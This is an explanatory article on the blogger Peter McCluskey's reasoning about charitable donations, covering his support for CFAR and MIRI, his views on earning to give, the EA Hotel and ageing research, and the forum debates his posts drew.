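# Peter McCluskey's published reasoning about donations to AI-risk charities

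## Who is Peter McCluskey, and what has he published about his donations?

Peter McCluskey is a stock market speculator who has written the Bayesian Investor Blog since October 2004. He also donates to charities concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Most of that support has gone to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops meant to improve people's reasoning.

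He has explained his giving in a few blog posts, some of them years apart, and in comments on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. His blog has no yearly report of his gifts.

On his forum profile, McCluskey describes himself as a speculator who has long taken part in transhumanist and related communities. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and much of the early discussion of dangerous AI took place among them. The titles in the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* fit that description. In the blog's first two months, he reported on a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, and wrote about settlements at sea and futures markets on elections. He published a post called "AI Risks" in September 2006. Charity is a minor subject on the blog, where by May 2026 he had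 filed 109 posts under artificial intelligence, 114 under health and 88 under investing, and had written 289 book reviews.

In forum comments collected in *All of PeterMcCluskey's Comments + Replies*, McCluskey recalled reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the best-known AI-risk charity, when Yudkowsky was writing that he had no time to be a teenager. He also mentioned taking part in a startup related to advanced nanotechnology about twenty years earlier. He wrote that he had unpleasant memories of the 1984 bubble in technology stocks, when he was slow to admit that success in a rising market had not taught him to handle every kind of market. He posts as PeterMcCluskey on both the forum and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started.

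### The charities and the movement around them

Yudkowsky's charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. For most of its history it did theoretical research on how to make such AI safe. More recently it has turned to warning the public and governments.

CFAR grew out of the same circle. It tries to help people reason better, hoping they will then choose better problems and make fewer large mistakes. McCluskey described its early years in a forum discussion about whether effective altruist organisations ever conclude that their own work is inadequate. In 2012, he wrote, CFAR focused on teaching effective altruists to be fluent in Bayesian reasoning (using the rules of probability to revise beliefs as evidence comes in) and to follow the advice in the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky.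 The staff saw little effect and, after much trial and error, dropped large parts of the curriculum.

Asked for more detail on what had gone wrong, McCluskey said that participants became more rational about flossing regularly but rarely noticed how little they accomplished by arguing at length with people who were wrong on the internet. Noticing that often requires asking embarrassing questions about one's own motives, which people tend to avoid. He conceded that CFAR had judged itself on a subjective impression, not a cost-benefit calculation. Another user reasonably asked whether the content had really been the problem, and whether CFAR was any more effective after abandoning its old method.

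Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some members do the work themselves, as researchers or charity staff. Others, including McCluskey, earn to give, which means that they choose or keep well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. He opened *The Future of Earning to Give* (2019) by warning that his commitment to this strategy had probably biased him. The opening post of a later EA Forum discussion, *Debate: Are enough EAs earning to give?*, used a 2024 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities to put the share of effective altruists who earn to give at roughly 15 per cent. The post added that some of those people had probably pledged a tenth of their income without trying to earn as much as they could.

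### Why small donors mattered

In the 2000s and early 2010s, few foundations took smarter-than-human AI seriously as a danger, and the groups working on it depended heavily on individual donors. These groups were small enough that someone with a good income, but not a fortune, could fund a noticeable part of a group's work for a year.

A donation could also make a cause more respectable, an effect McCluskey described for ageing research in *Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging* (2018). He had given what he called "a decent amount" to the Methuselah Mouse Prize, a prize fund associated with the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, when the fund was young. The sums involved were then small enough that his money might plausibly have made de Grey's approach look more prestigious. He stopped giving to that line of work once progress depended on much larger budgets. Existential-risk charities were undergoing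 the same change as he wrote, and he was unsure how much longer they would remain a better use of his money than ageing research.

Ten months later, he was firmer about this in *The Future of Earning to Give*. He wrote that a shortage of money had clearly held effective altruists back around 2014, but that by 2019 causes concerned with the far future had almost enough. Shortages of talent and vetting (judging whether a person or project deserves funding) had become at least as important. The main reason for the change was the arrival of very large funders, above all Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that draws on a Facebook founder's fortune.

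Large funders can also fail. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had promised large sums to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. One forum user, Nathan Young, told McCluskey that this had put half the resources for combating human extinction at risk. The figure was rough, but the work did depend on FTX money. McCluskey doubted that he would have detected anything by questioning FTX itself. He thought he might have grown suspicious if he had questioned people who had previously worked with Bankman-Fried, but he could not think what would have prompted him to do so.

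Individual donors still matter to MIRI. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser since 2019, and individual supporters gave $1,802,437 directly, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Matching funds brought the total to $3,409,437. That was little more than half of the $6 million target, but MIRI called it the strongest fundraising result in its history. Major donations afterward roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Donors like McCluskey now give alongside people whose donations are large enough to change MIRI's whole budget, which was much less common when he began giving.

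### The posts on charity

His earliest posts on the subject discuss charity in general and mention no gifts of his own. The first came a month after he started the blog. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a scheme of "charity angels" to address donors' lack of knowledge about who deserves their help, which McCluskey agreed was a serious problem. McCluskey (2004), in *Charity Angels*, doubted that the scheme would work, because it seemed to require the same knowledge that donors lacked. A donor would have to know what a typical worthy recipient looks like or hire someone who knows better, and Hanson had given strong reasons in another paper to doubt that a donor can do that.

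McCluskey then considered a case more favourable to the scheme, in which donors can state the right criteria and the real difficulty is telling honest claims of meeting them from dishonest ones. Even then, as he read it, the scheme rewarded people for failing to make that distinction. He thought a variant called "Tell Off A Jerk" was somewhat closer to workable, but saw a danger that people would split into camps and use donations to reward retaliation against each other. His first objection closely resembles his 2019 reasoning about professional charity evaluators, whom he thought no easier to judge than the charities.

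Hanson used the phrase again in *Be A Charity Angel*, addressed to people who fund "intellectual charities", where the money mostly pays thinkers to develop and spread ideas. Many AI-risk groups fit that description. Hanson urged these donors to consider the advantages of prizes over grants, and prizes became a lasting interest of McCluskey's too.

In *Misers, Markets, and Philanthropists*, McCluskey (2005) described a lecture he attended in May 2005 at San Jose State University, where Dwight R. Lee argued that misers do more good than philanthropists. According to Lee, a miser who hides cash in the basement takes it out of circulation, which slightly raises the value of everyone else's money. This benefit is spread so thinly that nobody has much reason to notice it, whereas philanthropists help a concentrated group who do notice. McCluskey accepted that this explains why people overrate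 philanthropists and underrate misers, though he wondered whether central banks often cancel the miser's effect. He was less persuaded by the main thesis because Lee had made arbitrary assumptions about how well philanthropists spend their money. McCluskey thought those assumptions were probably too favorable to many philanthropists, an error that would have weakened Lee's own case.

McCluskey (2013), in *Charity for Corporations*, started from another of Hanson's remarks, that people seem to make too few charitable donations to for-profit companies. McCluskey thought some of this giving already happened under other names. People back Kickstarter projects partly out of charity, and venture capitalists occasionally lean towards worthier causes. He also wondered whether some employees accept lower pay for jobs that sound useful to the world. He did not expect the idea to become popular soon.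 Five years later, he had a practical reason to consider such a gift to a company working on Alzheimer's disease, but he could not tell whether his reluctance was rational.

From December 2015, the posts deal more directly with his own decisions. The table gives the dates and subjects of the main ones. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

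| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2004 | *Charity Angels* | Doubts about a scheme for finding worthy recipients |
| 11 May 2005 | *Misers, Markets, and Philanthropists* | A lecture comparing hoarders with donors |
| 12 April 2013 | *Charity for Corporations* | Charitable support for profit-making companies |
| 25 September 2013 | *Reinventing Philanthropy* | Philanthropy |
| 6 December 2015 | *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* | Organisations working on AGI risk |
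| 22 December 2016 | *The AI Safety Landscape* | AI safety |
| 20 December 2018 | *Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging* | Whether to fund the Longevity Research Institute, and the alternatives |
| 13 October 2019 | *The Future of Earning to Give* | Why most effective altruists should still earn to give |
| Between late May and mid-October 2026 | *Donations* | Charitable donations |

Three of these posts appeared in December, when many Americans settle their giving for the tax year, but the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* show that they are not part of a regular December series. In December 2017 McCluskey posted about a herbal supplement and about Moore's law, and none of his December titles from 2019 to 2025 concerns charity. Almost seven years separate the 2019 post from *Donations*, which he published between posts on rising interest rates and AI regulation.

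The posts also differ in kind from a report. McCluskey wrote *Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging* to clarify his own thoughts about the Longevity Research Institute, a small charity planning studies in mice. Near the end, he admitted that writing the post had not helped him decide, and he hoped readers might help him.

### The discussion they drew

Two readers who replied to the 2018 post on the blog disagreed about whether a gift to the institute would help. One pointed out that potential founders watch how easily the best existing programmes raise money, so a gift might encourage someone to start the more ambitious charity McCluskey hoped for. Alternatively, he could look for such founders himself and offer them their first funding. This reader had found a real gap in the case for waiting, since a donor who holds back until something better appears may make it less likely to appear. The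 other reader thought a donation would achieve approximately nothing. This reader wrote that people were interested in the institute because its head, Sarah Constantin, was well known among rationalists, and that its plan to repeat an implausible Russian study of a neuropeptide in mice was worthless. The argument relied on the general history of drug development and included no figures.

*The Future of Earning to Give* had a larger audience. McCluskey linked it on the EA Forum the day it came out, and by 2025 the link post had 70 points and 34 comments. It is also the first item in the reading list of *Debate: Are enough EAs earning to give?*, which was posted at least five years later.

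McCluskey has also posted more than a hundred comments on the forum, few of them about donations. In one he asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had become less able to raise money because they lacked results. People who replied named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and RAISE, a defunct project to build an online course in AI safety. In another comment he said he saw no high-value way to donate to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, because it seemed to grow through peer pressure and hardly at all through research or marketing. Andy McKenzie, a researcher in the field, agreed that no good opportunity was obvious, but said nobody had tested very thoroughly whether a lower price would bring in more people.

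In a comment that bears directly on when he gives, McCluskey wrote that his donations depend significantly on his expectation that other people will give more as they grow richer and as more of them realize that AI matters.

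## How does he decide which charities to fund?

McCluskey judges a young charity mainly by the people who run it. He took this approach from angel investing, in which people put their own money into companies with little track record. At first he tried to fund anyone with a good idea, and that worked poorly. He then followed the advice of good venture capitalists and looked for signs of unusual competence in founders. He described this change in a 2019 forum comment, adding that he still had little reason to think he was good at angel investing.

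McCluskey expects many charity teams to have decent ideas, so a decent idea is not enough to earn his support. He wants to find the best 5 per cent of early-stage charities, which he expects to be worth more than ten times the average. He thinks judging a founder is harder than judging a business idea, so he rarely does it. In 2019 he was already evaluating some projects without a track record and was reluctant to take on more. He may therefore pass over a charity without having found anything wrong with it.

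His earliest example of a donation that began with a good impression of one person is the Methuselah Mouse Prize. He gave to it for several years from 2003, when Aubrey de Grey had "approximately no relevant credentials" beyond a good speech at the Foresight Institute and a similar paper on a little-known website. His gifts to CFAR began the same way. He also respected the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler early in their careers. He bought their first books but did not fund their organisations at the start, because he was not looking for effective charities until he heard of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He still thought well of all these people, and he named no founders who had impressed him and then achieved little, so the examples do not show how often his impressions are right.

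He also prefers small charities that big philanthropists are likely to overlook. In *Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging*, he wrote that he would put de Grey's research programme near the top of his list if he had more than $100 million a year to give, but his budget was far smaller.

He also asks whether money would remove the real obstacle. He had given small amounts to MAPS, a nonprofit that studies psychedelic drugs as treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but did not think of these as effective altruist donations. He had easily come across another treatment that sounded about as promising and had been around for years without spreading, so he doubted that promising treatments were scarce. He suspected that therapists had little incentive to adopt quick cures, and that patients were more likely to recommend a therapist they had seen for a long time. He thought none of his doubts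 was quite enough to rule MAPS out, and he included it in his 2019 list of charities that could use more money.

### The EA Hotel

The EA Hotel provided cheap housing in Blackpool, England, for people doing unpaid effective altruist work. In early 2019 it was running out of money. A forum user who had booked a stay there was puzzled that such a popular project had so few donors. In *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* (2019), this user offered $100 for the most upvoted argument posted within a week.

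The user suggested comparing one researcher who has passed an established organisation's hiring process with ten who have not. Housing a resident at the hotel cost about £6,000, while hiring a researcher at such an organisation might cost £60,000, a figure the user admitted to making up. If each of the ten has a probability p of being as good as the one, the group will contain 10p such people on average. The hotel is the better choice if p is above 10 per cent and the other residents do no harm.

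McCluskey replied that if the ten were chosen at random, he was moderately confident that the one well-vetted researcher was the better choice. He thought the hotel might attract better people than a random selection would, but found it just as easy to imagine that it mainly selected people who were not good enough for a top organisation. He also worried that donors who funded every good idea would attract more bad projects, as investors did near the peak of the dot-com bubble.

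He had not studied the hotel's leaders, because "a bunch of little hints" suggested it was not worth his time. The only hint he described was the hotel's focus on low rent, which he associated with average and below-average effective altruists. This was weak evidence. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity in London, replied that probably none of the staff there would deny that rents profoundly affected their lives.

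One of the hotel's defenders compared donating to it with buying a venture capital firm's portfolio. Choosing individual residents to fund is more like angel investing, which takes much more time. A portfolio can succeed even if most of its projects fail, as long as a few do extremely well. Effective altruists call funding projects on this basis hits-based giving. The defender added that residents gave each other advice and support, that trustees helped oversee the vetting, and that only committed people would move to Blackpool.

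Another user pointed out that the startup investor Y Combinator puts small sums into many companies. McCluskey answered that Y Combinator still rejected many startups with plausible ideas and might be at least as selective as he was. The same user mentioned proposals to award research grants by lottery. McCluskey was unimpressed, because he blamed the problems of research funding mostly on poor incentives and thought people could do much better than random guessing.

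The portfolio comparison does not fully answer his objection, because a venture capital firm still has to choose its companies well, and he saw no sign that the hotel could choose people well. His comment won the prize with 33 votes, against 21 for each of the runners-up, but the voters had no measurement of p.

### How much depends on picking well

McCluskey's belief about the top 5 per cent can be used to estimate how good a donor's judgement has to be, although he did not do this arithmetic himself. If the average early-stage charity is worth 1 and those in the top 5 per cent are worth exactly 10 each, the top charities account for half of the total value and the other 95 per cent are worth about 0.53 each. A donor who funds one charity and picks a top one only half the time can expect about 5.3, much less than the 10 expected from funding ten at random.

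McCluskey put the multiple at "more than" ten, but it cannot be much higher. If no charity does harm, the top 5 per cent can be worth at most 20 times the average, because they would then account for all the value. At that limit, a donor who finds one of them half the time would only equal the ten random picks.

This comparison assumes, as in the hotel example, that the vetted choice costs ten times as much. McCluskey, however, can give the same amount to whichever charity he chooses, so finding a top charity half the time is more than five times as good as choosing at random. His founder test therefore makes more sense for choosing between charities of similar cost than for choosing one expensive researcher over ten cheap ones. In both cases, the test's value depends on how accurate his judgement is, and he has given no estimate of that.

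### Five approaches to ageing

McCluskey was more systematic in 2018, when he was deciding whether to support the Longevity Research Institute. He compared five approaches to ageing by their importance, tractability (how easily work could make progress) and neglectedness. He measured importance in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year of life in full health). He also guessed how likely each approach was to succeed with a given amount of money, and warned that most of the numbers were "crude intuitive guesses".

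The last column below is not his. It multiplies the QALYs he hoped for by the probability of success, then divides by the cost.

| Approach | Hoped-for QALYs | Tractability | Neglect | Chance of success (funding) | Expected QALYs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bredesen | 1 billion | Medium? | Medium? | 75% ($200 million) | 3.75 |
| Ageing clocks | 10 billion? | Low to medium? | Medium? | 20% ($1 billion?) | 2 |
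| SENS | 10 billion | Low | Medium? | 50% ($20 billion) | 0.25 |
| Basic research | 10 billion | Low | Low | 10% ($20 billion) | 0.05 |
| Longevity Research Institute | 100 million | Medium | High | 40% ($2 billion) | 0.02 |

Dale Bredesen treats Alzheimer's disease with a complex set of lifestyle changes, guided by standard medical tests. McCluskey thought this approach would probably help with at least half of age-related disease. Ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. De Grey's programme, SENS, aims to intervene in every process that might be an important cause of ageing.

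McCluskey liked the institute's willingness to study simple treatments that nobody could patent, but he expected only modest benefits from them. He reasoned that if a problem had a simple fix, evolution would probably have produced it already. A trial might take only a month or two to show that a drug made an 80-year-old as healthy as a 65-year-old, but it would need to be longer or much larger to detect a drug that made patients effectively a month or two younger. He also gave a simple treatment that worked modestly in mice only a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working well in people.

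By McCluskey's figures, Bredesen's approach offered almost 190 times as much value per dollar as the institute. He still called the institute the best current option for small donors focused on ageing, partly because he could not find a good way to fund Bredesen's work. The Buck Institute had been involved in that work, but when McCluskey heard its president speak, he saw no sign of eagerness to support it. He also thought Bredesen more likely than most to get more funding soon. As for the other options, SENS needed much larger budgets than McCluskey's, he assigned little value to basic research, and he had not found time to say much about the clocks. The institute he favoured was the only one of the five that he rated as highly neglected, and its early studies were fairly quick and cheap.

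The calculation also covers the full cost of developing each approach into treatments people can use, while a small donor to the institute would be paying for the first studies in mice. This partly reconciles his advice with his numbers, but a very large gap remains. He could have donated to Bredesen's company, though he had no clear intuition about how effective that would be. Even if such a gift were only a hundredth as effective as the table implies, it would do more than a gift to the institute. Either the company deserved a closer look or his guesses were too rough to use this way.

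He guessed, without giving figures, that he could find better charities outside ageing research, so he did not choose the institute. He worried that existential-risk charities would soon be well funded, which suggests that their shortage of money was part of what attracted him.

### Earning to give as the default

If most donors are poor at choosing charities, they might do more good by working on important problems themselves. But McCluskey argued in *The Future of Earning to Give* that most effective altruists should still earn to give. Enthusiasm for this had been falling for years, and he thought the shift was right at first but had gone too far. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, explained the shift in *Should you switch away from earning to give* (2016) by saying that the movement had already raised a lot of money, so additional money mattered less.

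He did not expect a few large foundations to fund everything worthwhile. He argued that venture capital has better incentives than charity, yet nobody would rely on the two best firms to fund every startup that deserves it. Any small group of funders will have blind spots and avoid some good projects because they look strange. Open Philanthropy also planned to cover at most half the needs of most good charities.

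If donors filled those gaps, he saw room for a trillion dollars or more in larger causes. His examples included a $50 billion prize for a cure for ageing, buying drug patents so that anyone could make the drugs, and cash payments to everyone in poor regions. He liked prizes partly because they make vetting easier. The funder only has to recognise success after it happens, while investors risking their own money try to predict who will succeed.

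He was less hopeful about paying more people to vet charities, because donors would then have to vet the vetters, which he thought was at least as hard. Similarly, he had never invested in a venture capital fund, because he did not expect to be able to evaluate, with reasonable effort, the funds that wanted more money.

On direct work, he thought it would be an odd coincidence if the people who believe in effective altruism had the skills that its organisations need. But he encouraged people to spend a year or two early in life looking for something better than earning to give. He thought even a 10 per cent chance of becoming a good AI safety researcher was worth a good deal of attention.

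McCluskey had only medium confidence in this overall picture and somewhat less in the specific evidence. He admitted that he was probably biased, and he tried to err on the side of pessimism about donors' ability to recognise good charities. That was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct a bias against direct work.

In the most upvoted comment in the 2025 forum discussion *Debate*, calebp took the opposite side, arguing that billions of dollars were already available and that nearly all the funders he had spoken to saw too few very exciting projects. He added that earning a lot is hard and that direct work exposes people to better giving opportunities. Jason doubted that most effective altruists could find a suitable job in the movement, just as few religious people are suited to being clergy. Calebp replied that many useful jobs are outside the movement's organisations, such as working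 for a member of Congress. That reply also weakens McCluskey's point about an odd coincidence, because McCluskey considered only the organisations' own needs.

The forum's topic page *Earning to give* reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, considers earning to give the best option for only a small proportion of the movement, mainly because the most promising causes tend to lack talent more than money. In a separate exchange, McCluskey interpreted the organisation's evidence differently. He wrote that the people employers hire may be hard to replace, but that employers seemed to rate average applicants as far less productive, which suggests that average applicants are easy to replace.

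In the 2025 discussion, David Moss reported that the median person earning to give in a 2020 survey donated $2,000, or 4.58 per cent of income. Only about 30 per cent gave at least a tenth of their income. McCluskey thought that if earning to give failed, the most likely reason would be poor choices of charity, but the survey figures suggest that many people who earn to give donate too little for their choice of charity to matter much.

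### When to give

In his 2019 argument, McCluskey assumed that donors should spend their money soon because good opportunities would become scarcer. He estimated that saving a life cost $5,000 to $10,000 and would cost $100,000 in a decade or so if effective altruist giving grew fairly well. He did not calculate the effect of investing first. Over ten years, a donor who did so would need to earn about 26 to 35 per cent a year to save as many lives, far more than stock markets usually return.

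He later remarked that he expects other people to donate more, which is another reason to give early. Money is most useful to a charity while few others are supporting it, and a gift made after larger donors arrive may add little. In *A rapid response to Celeste re e2g*, Nottingham describes another donor, Jeff Kaufman, who is trying to give sooner because he expects employees of the AI company Anthropic who share the movement's aims to have several billion dollars to donate soon.

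Other effective altruists prefer to invest now and donate later. *Future Funding/Talent/Capacity Constraints Matter, Too* cites Phil Trammell's view that these patient donors should view earning to give somewhat more favorably than people who want immediate results do. McCluskey also reasoned that if better opportunities were still to come, more people would need to search for them. He expected very few to succeed, and thought that most of the others should notice this after a few years and do something else.

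He did not always favour giving quickly. In 2018 he wondered whether to delay any decision on ageing research, because he saw a decent chance of finding a better option within a few years.

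## Which AI-risk organisations did he fund or pass over, and why?

McCluskey has described gifts to two organisations concerned with AI risk, MIRI and CFAR. He donated to MIRI in 2009 and gave it nothing more until 2016. He began giving to CFAR in early 2013 and later called those donations his largest up to that point. He wrote about giving again in the 2026 post *Donations*.

He did not say how much he gave MIRI and CFAR, except to call the 2016 gift "modest". *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) lists several hundred donors and the sums they had given to various charities, but does not include McCluskey. This may mean only that nobody had published his donations. Among the individuals listed as giving to CFAR, Blake Borgeson had given $90,000, Richard Schwall $75,000 and Loren Merritt $40,000, while several others had given between $150 and $4,000.

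### CFAR from 2013

McCluskey wrote that when he began giving to CFAR, its track record was "rather weak" and hardly anyone had heard of it except people who had attended its workshops. He relied largely on his impression of Anna Salamon, one of its founders, whom he had got to know for reasons that had little to do with effective altruism. That July he moved to Berkeley, partly to be closer to CFAR and the "interesting people" around it, as he announced in *I've Moved* (2013).

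Knowing the staff gave him information that most donors lacked, and he needs that kind of information to judge founders by their competence. It also made him less detached, since someone who has moved house partly to be near a charity may find it harder to decide the charity is failing.

McCluskey also began giving at an awkward time, soon after the failed 2012 curriculum and around when the teaching was at its weakest. This makes sense if he was betting on the staff's ability to notice a failure and change course. They did drop the bad curriculum, but that doesn't show that the new one worked.

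McCluskey donated mainly for the chance of improving the reasoning of people who might influence existential risks, including mainstream AI researchers with no interest in effective altruism or the LessWrong rationality community. Such researchers are unlikely to pay for a workshop run by a little-known charity, and he thought free places were important for attracting the most influential ones. When a forum user raised the idea of CFAR becoming "cash-flow positive", McCluskey took this to mean relying on participants' fees and replied that he did not consider it a desirable goal.

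By late December 2019, McCluskey had written that nearly all of CFAR's activity was motivated by its effects on people likely to affect AI. As a donor, he did not distinguish much between CFAR's types of workshop, and he presumed that each suited slightly different skills and strategies. He also thought CFAR probably could not predict whether a particular person would end up working on AI, so he did not want it to admit only the people who looked most likely to.

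On this view, a donor pays to train many people in order to reach a few who matter a great deal, without knowing in advance who they are. The average participant's improvement is therefore a poor guide to what the money achieved. McCluskey made a similar argument against a published analysis of CFAR by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. McCluskey objected that the analysis focused on the charity's track record, although its expected value came mainly from possible results that the track record did not measure.

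CFAR had tested its training in a randomised controlled trial, which compared people randomly assigned to receive the training with people who went without it. McCluskey called the results disappointing, though he doubted that they were CFAR's main reason for changing its approach.

McCluskey thought CFAR had not documented its successes well partly because it had come to prioritise changes that were harder to measure. In his account, its early curriculum had followed an academic fashion for studying the most provably irrational behaviour, even where other behaviour did more harm.

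He was right that a track record can miss what matters most. If one workshop leads a senior researcher to abandon a dangerous project, a comparison of average participants will probably not detect it. But even that rare success depends on the workshop changing how someone reasons, and the trial provided little evidence that the training it tested did so reliably. If CFAR then replaced much of that training, the trial is little evidence for or against the replacement, and the donor is left with their opinion of the staff.

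This makes McCluskey's case for CFAR difficult to test. He did not describe any result that would have persuaded him to stop giving. A donor who accepted his theory could ask AI researchers who had attended CFAR workshops what they did differently afterwards, and compare their answers with those of similar researchers who had not attended. That would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it would examine the people his argument depends on.

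McCluskey took CFAR's early failure as evidence that first attempts at effective altruist work tend to be mistaken. He expected that most effective altruists who learned about CFAR after about 2014 underestimated this evidence because they underestimated how wrong its first strategies had been. He thought this was partly because writers on LessWrong had gradually paid less attention to Bayes's theorem and Yudkowsky's Sequences without saying much about the change. If he is right, a new charity's initial plan deserves less weight than its staff's ability to replace it.

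### MIRI and the cost of respectability

In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), McCluskey gave his reasons for returning to MIRI. Two and a half years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI, and McCluskey had found this somewhat plausible. By 2016 the subject had become much more respectable. At that year's EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, he found one of MIRI's talks a bit hard to distinguish from one by someone with fairly mainstream AI affiliations.

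He gave most of the credit to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI that far surpasses human ability. He had been mildly disappointed that the book had so little effect on people who already followed the subject. But it looked academic and neutral enough for many others to cite comfortably. Similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI had lacked prestige in universities.

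MIRI had also moved somewhat closer to what mainstream researchers in machine learning expected. OpenAI, founded a year earlier, had been quietly shifting towards MIRI's concerns, although McCluskey was very unclear how large that shift was. He thought the researcher Paul Christiano deserved some credit for both changes. (His view of OpenAI seems to have soured since. The *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* include a post from June 2024 titled *Boycott OpenAI*.)

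All this should have helped MIRI raise money. It had shown signs of increasing competence, and Yudkowsky's story *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* seemed to have drawn many new people into the community interested in its work. MIRI received one big grant from Open Philanthropy, which McCluskey thought it probably could not have won while mainstream researchers considered its concerns too far-fetched to discuss. But donations from its usual supporters had stagnated.

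McCluskey suspected that MIRI had previously benefited from polarisation. When people saw one tribe that cared about AI risk and another that promoted AI, MIRI's supporters were energised by backing their own side. They lost some of that energy once the line between MIRI and mainstream researchers blurred.

If donors do behave this way, a charity can raise more by presenting itself as the opponent of a powerful group than by working on a neglected problem. Even if this incentive affects only the charity's marketing, it will tempt the charity into alarmism that damages its own cause. McCluskey thought AI-risk organisations had resisted the temptation, at least recently, but he considered it risky to keep tempting them. This was partly why he donated to MIRI despite being unsure of the value of its work.

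McCluskey gave MIRI a small donation partly to offset what he saw as a mistake by other donors. He believed that MIRI had become more cooperative and was losing support as a result. One modest donation could hardly change MIRI's incentives, but his public explanation might persuade other donors to do the same, so it was probably worth more than the money.

McCluskey's tribal explanation for MIRI's stagnant donations was less well supported than his account of the incentive. Some of MIRI's supporters may have seen the Open Philanthropy grant and decided that their money would do more good elsewhere. Others may have switched to the newer AI safety groups, which, he noted in the same post, were attracting plenty of money. He offered no evidence about why earlier supporters stopped giving or didn't give more, which would be needed to distinguish these explanations from his.

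Most of those newer groups had not yet explained enough of a strategy to make McCluskey optimistic that donors' money was well spent. He still endorsed the ideas in his December 2015 post, *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?*, but he could not tell how much variety of approach the new organisations had added, and additional charities are less useful if they all try much the same thing.

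He did not name the groups he had in mind, so his doubts are hard to check against what those groups later achieved. In a later forum discussion, McCluskey wrote that donors who notice more "grift" become less willing to believe what new organisations claim, and so miss some of the best opportunities. He was more worried about this than about the share of money that went to waste.

McCluskey cited Bostrom and Drexler as examples of the people effective altruism needed, but added that they did not seem to be short of money, so a donation would probably have changed little.

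### OAK, ALLFED and a forecasting blog

McCluskey came closer to funding OAK, a charity that teaches meditation. He thought it aimed to train people likely to have an important influence on AI, "to help them be kinder or something like that". This overlapped a good deal with his reasons for supporting CFAR, because both charities hoped to reduce risk by changing the people who would make the decisions.

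He attended a two-day OAK retreat and thought it was run professionally enough to help its trainees a lot. His intuition was that it would mainly make them happier, and would change their behaviour less than CFAR had changed its participants'. He considered OAK as an effective altruist donation but decided it was not quite effective enough.

Two days at a retreat is a small sample, especially compared with his years of contact with CFAR. McCluskey acknowledged that OAK was probably better known to the person who had promoted a grant to it at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. He may have been right about OAK, but familiarity could also explain some of the difference in how he judged the two organisations, since he had seen CFAR's results among people he knew but had to guess what would happen after OAK's retreat.

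He was surprised that the same fund had given more to OAK than to ALLFED, which works on ways of feeding people after a catastrophe that ruins ordinary farming. He evidently thought more highly of ALLFED than the fund's grants suggested, but he did not mention giving to it himself. McCluskey wrote elsewhere that resilience seems to matter for human safety mainly because of risks to the food supply, and that he was not too concerned about those because the world produces a good deal more food than its population needs.

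That surplus would help if harvests failed moderately, but it would be much less reassuring if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for years, which is the kind of disaster ALLFED prepares for. His surprise at the grants is therefore best read as a comparison between two charities, and it is little evidence of how much money he thought ALLFED should have.

McCluskey's account at Manifund, a website where users can fund charitable projects and trade stakes in them, lists exact sums. By about 2023, he had deposited two payments of $5,000. He spent $501 in a trade connected with a blog about forecasting global catastrophic risks, and later received $225 from another trade in the same project. He also spent $1,239 on a project about resolving political controversies collaboratively. Because users can sell their stakes, these payments were closer to investments than to gifts.

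On the same site he vouched for Damien, a forecaster he had met in a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He wrote that Damien seemed more competent and diligent than most superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments. As with Salamon, he relied on an impression from direct contact, but this time he had also seen the person do the kind of work in question.

### MIRI since 2025

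In 2016 McCluskey praised AI-risk organisations for resisting alarmism. MIRI's message has since become much starker. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods.

McCluskey wrote about MIRI's case three times in just over a month. The *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* list *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* on 6 September, *If Anyone Builds It* on 26 September and *IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* on 8 October. IABIED stands for the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

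Some of McCluskey's forum comments are relevant to the policies that people with MIRI's views tend to favour. He thought there were many ways to slow AI development but worried that it was misleading to call any of them a pause. He doubted that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. If he is right, governments cannot stop such AI altogether, though a campaign for them to do so might still win a useful delay.

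He was open to public warnings. He thought a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems had too few big names to have much effect, and he hoped to see a better version soon. He also argued against focusing too heavily on what was politically feasible that year. He thought a fair amount of attention should go to preparing for a time when experts agreed more about the danger.

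McCluskey also worried about opposing camps in these comments. Replying to a suggestion that AI safety be presented as a problem of companies imposing harm on everyone else, he warned that it was risky to connect the subject to one side of an ideological conflict. His concern here was that campaigners might start such a conflict for political reasons, whereas in 2016 it was that donors would reward one.

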